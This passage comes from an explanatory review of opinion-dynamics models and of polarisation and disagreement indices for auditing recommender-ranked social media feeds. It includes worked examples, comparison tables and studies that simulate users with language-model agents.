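where w is the weight on the person's current opinion, d is their total tie weight, and S is the weighted sum of their contacts' opinions. S is therefore the contacts' total support for position 1, and d − S is their total support for position 0. The person multiplies the first by x^β and the second by (1 − x)^β, so they give more weight to whichever side they already favour. The bias parameter, β, sets how much more. When β is 0, this is DeGroot's model.

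Suppose someone with an opinion of 0.7 sees an even balance of views, with w = 1, d = 1 and S = 0.5. If β is 0, they move to 0.6. If β is 1, they stay at 0.7. If β is 2, they move to 0.733, and they will eventually reach 1 if they keep seeing the same balanced material.

The choice of feed matters differently under this rule. In the four-user network, suppose Ann and Ben start at 0.75, Carl and Dora start at 0.25, and w is 0. On the usual scale from −1 to 1, these opinions are ±0.5. The table shows where the opinions end up.

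| Bias, β | Mixed feed | Sorted feed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | All at 0 | All at 0 |
| 0.5 | All at 0 | ±0.99 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1 |
| 2 | ±1 | ±1 |

With moderate bias, the sorted feed does far more damage than in the FJ model. With strong bias, both feeds drive everyone to the extremes, but the sorted feed does so faster. Dandekar and colleagues give the general rule for two equal groups whose members have h times as many ties to their own side as to the other, with h above 1. The groups agree if β is below 2/(h + 1), remain divided if β is at least 2/(h + 1) but below 1, and go to opposite extremes if β is 1 or more. For the sorted feed, h is 19, so any β of at least 0.1 prevents agreement.

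The weakness of this model is that β is as hard to observe as c, the strength of influence. The model also has no innate opinions to hold people back, so their opinions can go all the way to 0 or 1.

Dandekar and colleagues also apply the idea to book recommenders. They label each book red or blue and treat the share of red books a person owns as that person's opinion. An algorithm that always recommends the most relevant book polarises everybody, because it shows someone who owns 70% red books only red ones. Two other algorithms pick a random book the person owns and suggest a similar one. If 60% of their suggestions to this person were red and the person accepted both colours equally often, the new books would be more balanced than the old ones. But if the person accepted 70% of red suggestions and 30% of blue ones, about 78% of the new books would be red. The same algorithm can therefore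 moderate some users and polarise others, depending on which suggestions they accept.

### Ignoring or rejecting distant opinions

In the Hegselmann–Krause model and similar ones, people average their opinions only with those that fall within a certain distance of their own. Luan, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, looked for signs of such a limit on Reddit and Twitter. They compared the range of opinions among the accounts each user replied to or followed with the range in randomly rewired networks. The real ranges were narrower, by about 0.6 standard deviations in two reply networks, and the pattern was stronger in follow networks.

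Luan and colleagues studied who interacts with whom, not how opinions change. The narrow range of contacts they found could mean that people ignore distant opinions, but it could also arise if people choose like-minded contacts and then average with them, as in the FJ model. Some of the replies may also have been attempts to argue.

In other models, people move away from opinions they dislike. *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) cites experimental evidence from 2018 that seeing opposing political views can increase polarisation in some settings. A simple way to represent this in the FJ update rule is to make the weight on an opponent's tie negative and limit opinions to the range from −1 to 1.

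The next table applies three rules to the four users, this time with innate opinions of ±0.5. In the second row, opponents are too far away to have any influence.

| Response to opponents | P, mixed feed | P, sorted feed | Sorted ÷ mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move towards them (FJ) | 0.111 | 0.694 | 6.25 |
| Ignore them | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Move away from them | 4 | 1.563 | 0.39 |

The exposure data are the same in every row, but the verdict on the sorted feed changes from harmful to neutral to beneficial. If people move away from opponents, the mixed feed pushes all four to the ends of the scale, while the sorted feed removes most of their exposure to opponents and leaves them at ±0.625. Varying C and the opinion estimates, as in the audit procedure above, wouldn't reveal this uncertainty, because every run would use the same rule.

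Real users may follow more than one of these rules, depending on the post. Someone might move towards a friend's careful argument and away from a stranger's insult.

### When influence runs one way

Biondi and colleagues prove that the general FJ model can produce growing division without biased assimilation if some people influence others more than others influence them. A person's total influence is the sum of the shares that their innate opinion has in everyone's expressed opinion. In the restricted model with symmetric ties, everyone's total is 1. If the totals differ, then for some set of innate opinions, the sum of squared expressed opinions ends up higher than it started.

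That sum measures distance from neutrality, so it also rises when everyone moves to the same side. For P, which measures distance from the mean, Biondi and colleagues guarantee a rise only under a further condition. A small example shows that P can rise.

Two popular accounts have opinions of +1 and −1 and are not influenced by anyone. Four other users have an innate opinion of 0. Two of them follow each account, giving half their weight to it and half to their own innate opinion, so two express an opinion of 0.5 and two express −0.5. The sum of squared opinions rises from 2 before any influence to 2 + 4 × 0.5² = 3 after it. The mean is 0 before and after, so the sum equals P, which has therefore risen by 50%.

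An auditor who made the ties symmetric would get the opposite result. Averaging the two directions gives each tie a weight of 0.5 in each direction, so the followers moderate the accounts. The accounts end up at ±0.6 and the followers at ±0.2, and P is 0.88. The auditor would report that influence had cut polarisation by 56%.

One-way ties can also change the average opinion, which symmetric ties can't. If all four users follow the account at +1, the average rises from 0 to 1/3.

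This matters for AI-ranked feeds because they often show posts from popular accounts to people who don't follow them. Such an account may reach a million strangers while reading posts from only a few of them. Zhou and colleagues' timeline model adds an equal influence in the other direction, which hides the effect of one-way influence. This added influence also guarantees that, in their model, a feed can't raise P + D compared with no feed. In the six-user example, which starts with no ties, adding the one-way ties raises P + D from 2 to 4.

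The order in which people see posts can further increase the influence of popular accounts. Biondi and colleagues (2025) simulated cascades on a Facebook network of 1,519 users and two smaller networks. Well-connected users tended to receive a post early, when few others had shared it, so they met fewer opposing views and kept their own opinions. When everyone was equally susceptible and reshared half the posts they received, polarisation was higher than in the standard FJ model on all three networks. When well-connected users were the most susceptible, it was often lower.

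Allowing one-way influence answers only part of Dandekar and colleagues' objection. Each expressed opinion is still a weighted average of innate opinions, so nobody can end up outside the original range. The model can show an extreme account winning over moderates, but it can't show a group of moderates making each other extreme, whereas biased assimilation can produce both.

### Feeds that respond to their users

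On a real platform, users' reactions change the feed, which we have so far treated as fixed. Several researchers have added this feedback to the FJ model. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System and Users' Opinions*, trace the approach to a 2021 model by Rossi, Polderman and Frasca with a single user and two articles, one at each extreme. The recommender learns which article the user clicks on and shows it more often. This makes the user's opinion more extreme, and more extreme users click more.

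The result depends on the recommender having only extreme articles to choose from. A 2023 extension by Lanzetti and colleagues modelled a whole population of users and allowed articles with any opinion. According to Davidson and Ye, the recommender in that model left the overall distribution of opinions unchanged.

Davidson and Ye simulated 500 users who watch an endless stream of short videos, as on TikTok. The recommender bases its recommendations on which opinions a user has liked and watched before, and which are popular across all users. Each video pulls the user's opinion towards the one expressed in the video, in proportion to how much of it the user watches, while the user's initial opinion pulls their current opinion back.

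Researchers ran the model on two populations, one centred on neutral opinions and one already split into two camps. When the recommender strongly favoured videos like those a user had engaged with before, the spread of opinions in the neutral population rose by about 34% and the average squared opinion by about 69%. Opinions in the divided population moved closer together at every setting tested. Whether an algorithm passes an audit could therefore depend on the country in which it is tested.

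The viewing rule causes much of the increase. A user with an opinion of 0.5 watches 78% of a video that matches their opinion, 92% of one at +1 and 8% of one at −1. Davidson and Ye use FJ updating, but people in their model give the most weight to extreme content on their own side, which has an effect similar to biased assimilation. Real viewers might find extreme videos tiresome.

Their simulations also suggest that a widely shared video can reduce division. In one run, a video with an opinion of 0.1 went viral, and users' opinions gathered between about 0.1 and 0.2. This happened only in some runs, and a viral video at 0.9 would presumably be less desirable because it could draw opinions towards 0.9.

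*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) models changes in the opinions of content creators as well as users. Its model has 600 users, who influence each other through a social network, and 50 creators, who adjust their opinions to suit their audience. When the recommender offers users the creators who agree with them most, users gather in tight clusters around particular creators.

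To reduce clustering, Schüepp and colleagues base recommendations on the average opinion of everyone within a certain number of links of the user. With six links, the clusters mostly dissolve, but users see content much further from their own opinions, which lowers their satisfaction in the model. Three links achieve most of the reduction in clustering with a smaller loss of satisfaction. Schüepp and colleagues also tested three links on a Facebook network of 4,039 users, using opinions they generated themselves, and found less clustering than with purely personal recommendations.

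These results can't be converted directly into P, because the clustering measure compares each user's distance from their own cluster with their distance from the nearest other cluster. If every opinion moved halfway to the mean, the clustering score would stay the same but P would fall by 75%. A feed can therefore create clusters without creating much polarisation.

### Simulations with language-model agents

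Some researchers have replaced the formula with language models that play the users. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues did this in October 2026 with 100 agents that discussed remote work. At each step, one agent writes a post. Each recipient then gets the post, a description of its own current opinion and stubbornness, and a note on whether the author is a contact. It replies with a new opinion. Most experiments used two older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, and some used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

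The study compared a network without recommendations with four recommendation methods. Two added permanent links between users, and two showed individual posts to additional users. After 200 steps, the variance of opinions was 0.64 without recommendations and between 0.05 and 0.12 higher with them. The 95% confidence intervals for these increases were wide, from 0.01 to 0.10 for the smallest and from 0.04 to 0.21 for the largest.

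Part of the increase came from the number of posts agents saw. When Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues stopped each simulation after the same number of exposures, the increases shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. In some cases, a very large number of recommendations led to less polarisation than a moderate number, possibly because the extra posts brought together agents who disagreed.

In the FJ model, ties between people who already agree have no effect on polarisation. But in a simulation with two opposing groups of 20 agents, changing the number of ties within each group changed how polarisation developed.

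Tone also affected how far opinions moved. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues showed agents a post in favour of remote work, with or without a dismissive remark about people who disagree. Among agents who opposed remote work, the remark cut the average movement towards the post's author from 0.23 to 0.06, and the share who moved towards the author at all from 53% to 27%.

After reading a post from the other side, agents moved further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the language model. If people did the same, the third row of the earlier table would sometimes apply. But the agents may be acting out what they have learned about how stubborn people argue. Some of the language models also had biases. On average, DeepSeek's agents drifted slightly against remote work and GPT-4.1-mini's slightly in favour, while GPT-4o-mini's showed no clear drift.

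The agents had no memory of earlier posts, saw each post only once and couldn't reply to it. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how well such simulations reflect human behaviour. One test would be to show agents the posts that participants saw in a field experiment, such as the one by Piccardi and colleagues, and compare the two groups' answers.

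## Do the indices register the harm people worry about?

Even if people averaged opinions exactly as in the FJ model, P and D would only measure distances between opinions. People who worry about social media often fear something else, such as propaganda or hatred between political camps. A measure's construct validity is how well it captures the concept it stands for. One way to check it is to imagine a change that would clearly matter and recalculate the indices.

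### When a whole population moves

If every user's opinion moves 0.1 to the right, the mean moves by the same amount, so users' distances from the mean and the gaps between contacts stay the same. Polarisation (P) and disagreement (D) therefore don't change, although a shift of that size could decide an election.

Gauthier and colleagues found that users on X shifted towards conservative positions, but detected no effect on affective polarisation. The effect on P would depend on which users moved. The table shows three ways to move the four users' average opinion 0.1 to the right, starting from ±1/3 as under the mixed feed.

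| Who moves to the right | Mean opinion | P |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0.444 |
| Everyone, by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.444 |
| Only Ann and Ben, by 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.751 |
| Only Carl and Dora, by 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.218 |

On X, the shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, so P might have risen. But an auditor who looked only at P wouldn't have known that views had moved to the right.

Biondi and colleagues list several indices that measure distance from neutrality, including the sum of squared opinions and the sum of their absolute values. When all four users move 0.1 to the right, the sum of squares rises by 9%, from 0.444 to 0.484. The sum of absolute values stays at 1.333, because Carl and Dora move towards neutrality as far as Ann and Ben move away from it. Neither sum shows the direction, since a shift of 0.1 to the left gives the same values. Reporting the mean opinion alongside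 P and D is simpler. The auditor would have to measure the mean in a survey, because the symmetric FJ model can't predict a change in it.

### Distance and dislike

If Ann and Carl came to hate each other without changing their opinions, P and D would stay the same. Most experiments that re-ranked people's feeds measured this kind of dislike. P could still be a useful substitute for measuring dislike if people's dislike of their opponents closely matched the distance between their opinions.

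Political scientists disagree about how closely dislike between partisans tracks disagreement over policy. Turkenburg and van Erkel (2025) review the evidence in *Ideology and affective polarization*. Early research found only a marginal link and attributed dislike mainly to party identity. More recent experiments point to a stronger one. In an experiment by Orr and Huber, participants rated how warmly they felt towards a fictional person on a 100-degree scale. They were 23 degrees warmer towards somebody from their own party, but only 10 degrees warmer when they also knew the person's policy views. They were 28 degrees warmer towards somebody who shared their policy views, and 26 degrees warmer when they also knew the person's party.

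Dias and Lelkes objected that people may use policy views to guess someone's party. A participant who reads that a stranger opposes abortion may assume the stranger is a Republican. When they repeated the experiment with issues on which the parties' positions are less well known, party still mattered a good deal even after participants learned the stranger's views.

A feed that brings opinions closer should also reduce dislike if people dislike opponents for their opinions. But if they dislike the other party as a group, the polarisation index P could fall without anyone feeling warmer. In *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, Alam and Gill (2026) conclude that disagreement over issues and partisan animosity are only moderately related. P is therefore a poor substitute for a survey of how people feel about each other.

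Measures of dislike have problems too. Leininger, Grünewald and Buntfuß (2024), in *Ideological and Affective Polarization in Multiparty Systems*, cite research in which thermometer ratings correlated only moderately with anger, disgust and fear. They also cite evidence that affective polarisation falls steeply after an election, so an auditor who surveyed people before and after one could mistake this fall for an effect of the feed. Dislike also doesn't reliably indicate more serious harm. In *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, a study of antidemocratic attitudes in the United States, the most affectively polarised people were the most likely to support partisan censorship, but support for political violence was highest among the least polarised, so a regulator worried about violence should ask people about it directly.

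*Estimating affective polarization on a social network* proposes a measure that uses online interactions instead of surveys. It tracks whether people are more hostile to each other the more they disagree. An auditor who already had opinion estimates would also need a classifier that detects hostile replies. But a network where everyone is equally hostile to everyone else would get a low score, so the auditor should also report the overall level of hostility.

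### Two camps or a few extremists

P can also be the same for very different distributions of opinion. If four of eight users have opinion 0.5 and the other four have −0.5, P is 8 × 0.5² = 2. If six are neutral and the other two are at −1 and 1, P is 1² + 1² = 2. Most people would probably call only the population with two camps polarised.

Researchers have proposed several measures that take such groups into account. Musco, Ugander and colleagues (2021), in *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics*, recommend measures such as Sarle's bimodality coefficient, which is

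(skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

The bimodality coefficient is the square of the skewness plus one, divided by the kurtosis. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distances from the mean, divided by the variance squared. The coefficient is 1 for two equal camps and about 1/3 for a bell curve.

The Esteban–Ray index, which economists developed to study income, is proportional to

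Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢ^(1+α) πⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

where πᵢ is the share of people with opinion xᵢ. When α is 0, this is the average distance between two randomly chosen people, as Starnini and colleagues explain. A higher α gives large groups extra weight.

For *A New Opinion Polarization Index Developed by Integrating Expert Judgments*, Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima (2021) asked 60 polarisation researchers to rate how polarised 15 distributions of answers were, where the answers ran along a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Of the 44 experts whose explanations were analysed, 77% mentioned clustering into groups, 43% mentioned extreme opinions and 39% mentioned distance. Koudenburg and colleagues then built an index that best predicted the ratings. It counts pairs of people on opposite sides of neutral, giving more weight to pairs that are further apart, and ignores pairs on the same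 side.

| Measure | Two camps | Mostly neutral |
|---|---|---|
| P, as a share of its maximum | 25% | 25% |
| Esteban–Ray index (α = 0.8), as a share of its maximum | 50% | 34% |
| Koudenburg and colleagues' index, from 0 to 100 | 54 | 6 |
| Sarle's coefficient | 1 | 0.25 |

The difference also appears in less artificial cases. The next table shows two of the distributions the experts rated. P is calculated with "strongly disagree" as −1 and "strongly agree" as 1.

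| | Lopsided | Divided |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 40 | 7 |
| Disagree | 11 | 38 |
| Neutral | 28 | 8 |
| Agree | 19 | 37 |
| Strongly agree | 2 | 10 |
| P | 37.9 | 35.7 |
| Koudenburg and colleagues' index | 29 | 51 |

P is slightly higher for the lopsided distribution, in which many people strongly disagree but few are clearly in favour. The experts' index is much higher for the divided distribution.

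Defenders of P can point out that such reversals may be uncommon. In *A Polarized Discourse*, participants in three studies guessed how opinions were distributed among Australians. Across their guesses, Koudenburg and colleagues' index correlated at about 0.88 with the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The index also misses some differences of opinion. Aranda, Díaz and colleagues (2026) note in *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* that it is zero whenever one side of the scale is empty, even if the remaining people range from neutral to strongly in favour.

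A more serious problem is that P can fall when like-minded people unite. Esteban and Ray argued that polarisation should rise when two small neighbouring groups merge, because people identify more strongly with a larger group. Aranda and colleagues prove that variance fails this test. For example, suppose four users have innate opinions of 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, and a feed gives so much weight to ties within each side that the two sides' expressed opinions converge to about 0.75 and −0.75. An auditor using P would see polarisation fall by 10%, from 2.5 to 2.25, while the Esteban–Ray index with α = 0.8 rises by 49%.

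Choosing a better formula isn't straightforward, though. Aranda and colleagues compared measures with the experts' ranking using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. The Esteban–Ray index scored 0.89 with α = 0.8 but only 0.52 with α = 1.6. Their own measure, based on the effort needed to bring everyone to a common opinion, also scored 0.89, but they chose its settings using the same 15 distributions they tested it on.

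### Totals and averages

Both indices are sums, so they tend to be larger on larger platforms. Dividing P by the number of users gives the variance, and dividing D by the total tie weight gives the average squared gap between contacts. Biondi and colleagues also list a global disagreement index, which adds up the squared gaps between all pairs of users, tied or not. It equals P times the number of users, so it adds no new information for a fixed population.

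*Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization* (2025) sets out the basic requirement that multiplying the size of two populations by the same whole number shouldn't change which one any index ranks as more polarised. Both P and the variance meet this requirement, but only the variance allows a fair comparison between a small platform and a large one.

If two feeds have the same users and the same total tie weight, as in the audit procedure above, totals and averages always rank them in the same order. The rankings can differ when a feed drives people away. Suppose 40 users are split evenly between opinions of 0.8 and −0.8, and another 60 between 0.2 and −0.2. The total, P, is 28 and the average, the variance, is 0.28. If the 60 moderates leave and the other opinions stay the same, P falls by 9% to 25.6 but the variance more than doubles to 0.64, so the platform could report that polarisation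 fell while its critics report that it rose.

Changes in tie weight can have a similar effect on D. When the four users of the sorted feed double the weight they give to everything they read, the average squared gap between contacts falls by 27%, from 0.139 to 0.102. D still rises by 47%, from 0.556 to 0.816, because the ties count for more.

### How a platform could lower its score

If a regulator told a platform to lower D, the platform could do so by separating opponents, as Chitra and Musco's network administrator does. Removing every tie between the two camps in the four-user network would reduce D to zero and raise P to 4, its maximum.

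A platform told to lower P could do so by pushing everyone towards one view, so successful propaganda could look like depolarisation. Suppose it fills the four users' feeds with posts from a single account whose opinion is fixed at +1. Each user gives that account a weight of 9 and hears from nobody else. Ann and Ben stay at 1, while Carl and Dora move from −1 to 0.8. P among the four falls by 99%, from 4 to 0.04, and their average opinion rises from 0 to 0.9.

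Combining the indices requires deciding how much disagreement is worth a given amount of polarisation. Li and Zhao write the combined index as P + µD, where µ is the weight on disagreement. The mixed feed scores better than the sorted one when µ is below 7 and worse when µ is above 7. *Disagreement and Polarization in Two-Party Social Networks* (Yi and Patterson, 2019) weights D by ρ and P by 1 − ρ, which puts the same threshold at ρ = 0.875.

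The usual sum, P + D, sets µ to 1, but nothing about the harms supports that choice. Even the meaning of "equal weight" depends on whether the auditor adds totals or averages. Chitra and Musco's Reddit network has about 16 ties for every user. If each tie has weight 1, an auditor who adds the variance of opinions to the average squared gap between contacts gives D about a sixteenth of the weight it has in P + D.

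### When disagreement is worth having

Li and Zhao describe polarisation and disagreement as harmful to public security and want to reduce both, but many political scientists would object. Alam and Gill argue that ideological polarisation without animosity can be healthy for a democracy, because people who encounter different perspectives may find better solutions. Leininger and colleagues note that ideological polarisation may make compromise harder, but can also encourage people to vote by giving them a more meaningful choice.

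This objection applies especially to D. Opponents who never hear from each other contribute nothing to D, so a high value may mean that people are having the arguments a democracy needs. D doesn't measure whether those discussions are useful or hostile. Koudenburg and colleagues cite evidence that discussing disagreements can increase tolerance, but that people avoid such discussions when they see the other side as an incompatible group.

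Defenders can reply that P and D are warning signs to report together, not targets. *SimPol* (2026), which simulates political beliefs in European countries, similarly treats polarisation measures in general as complementary diagnostics rather than interchangeable definitions. Starnini and colleagues ask researchers to specify which aspect of polarisation they are measuring.

Reporting polarisation (P) and disagreement (D) together helps with some of the problems. An auditor who sees D fall while P rises has reason to suspect that the feed is separating opponents. If both fall, the mean opinion can show whether everyone has moved towards one side. But the two indices still wouldn't reveal hostility or distinguish two camps from a few extremists. And if a regulator based fines on them, platforms would treat them as targets, whatever the auditor called them. It would be safer to use the indices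 to decide which feeds to investigate further.

### Other measures on the same cases

The alternatives to P and D miss different things. The table applies four of them to the cases above. Cross-group exposure is the share of what users see that comes from people on the other side of the mean. The figures for the eight users assume that everyone hears equally from everyone else.

| Measure | Everyone moves 0.1 to the right | More hostility, same opinions | Two camps or mostly neutral | Mixed or sorted feed |
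|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | No change | No change | 2 for both | 0.444 or 2.778 |
| Sarle's coefficient | No change | No change | 1 or 0.25 | 1 for both |
| Cross-group exposure | No change | No change | 57% or 25% | 50% or 5% |
| Variance of predicted ratings | No change if all ratings rise equally | No change if ratings stay the same | Can be the same for both | Depends on the recommender |
| Random-walk segregation | No change if recommendations stay the same | No change if recommendations stay the same | Doesn't use opinions | Depends on links between items |

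Sarle's coefficient detects the two camps but doesn't distinguish the mixed feed from the sorted one, because it ignores how far apart the camps are. Two camps at ±0.048, which Chitra and Musco would call a fragile consensus, get the same score as two camps at ±1. Koudenburg and colleagues consider this a flaw, since conflict is more likely when opinions are further apart.

Musco, Ugander and colleagues see it as an advantage that Sarle's coefficient ignores the absolute distances between opinions. They argue that people's sense of living in a polarised society depends more on groups than on those distances. They also use the coefficient to answer Dandekar and colleagues' objection that averaging can't explain growing division. Starting from random opinions, they ran DeGroot's averaging model on 100 Facebook college networks. Opinions converged, but the coefficient rose in all but five networks,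 because the small differences that remained increasingly followed the networks' communities.

Musco, Ugander and colleagues also propose average local agreement, the share of a user's contacts who are on the same side of the mean. This is the reverse of cross-group exposure, and it easily detects the sorted feed if the auditor weights contacts by exposure. But it is unreliable when many people are near the mean, because anyone exactly at the mean counts as being on the positive side. In the mostly neutral population, this puts six neutral users in the same group as the extremist at 1, so local agreement is 75%, compared with 43% for the two camps. The population that most people would call less polarised therefore looks more divided.

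*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella, 2019) measures a recommender's polarisation by how much its predicted ratings for the same item vary between users. A platform could calculate this without estimating anyone's politics. But like P, the measure can't distinguish two camps from a few extremists. If a recommender predicts that four users will give a film four stars and another four will give it two, the variance is 1. It is also 1 if the recommender predicts three stars for six users, one star for another and five for the last.

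This measure is also easy to influence. Rastegarpanah and colleagues added fake users to a recommender and chose their ratings so that its predictions for real users would change. Adding about 1% more users was typically enough to improve polarisation or fairness by about 50%. They propose this as a remedy, but a change in predictions doesn't show that real users' opinions have changed, and someone else could use the same method to increase polarisation.

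In *A Network-centric Framework for Auditing Recommendation Systems*, Dash, Mukherjee and Ghosh (2019) audited film recommendations without user data. They collected the recommendations on film pages at IMDb, Google Play and Netflix's DVD service, and linked each film to those recommended on its page. They then simulated 1,100 users in 110 groups. At each step, a user either followed a recommendation or jumped to a random film, and groups differed in where they started and how often they jumped. They used two measures adapted from research on residential segregation to compare the films that different groups saw. IMDb's recommendations separated users the least and Google Play's the most.

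An outside auditor could use this method on political videos after labelling each by slant. It would show whether recommendations keep left-wing and right-wing viewpoints apart, but not what viewers on either side think. Dash and colleagues also collected every page without logging in, whereas a feed such as TikTok's adapts to each viewer and has no single set of links to follow. The auditor would have to use sock puppets or real users' feeds to find out where each kind of viewer ends up.
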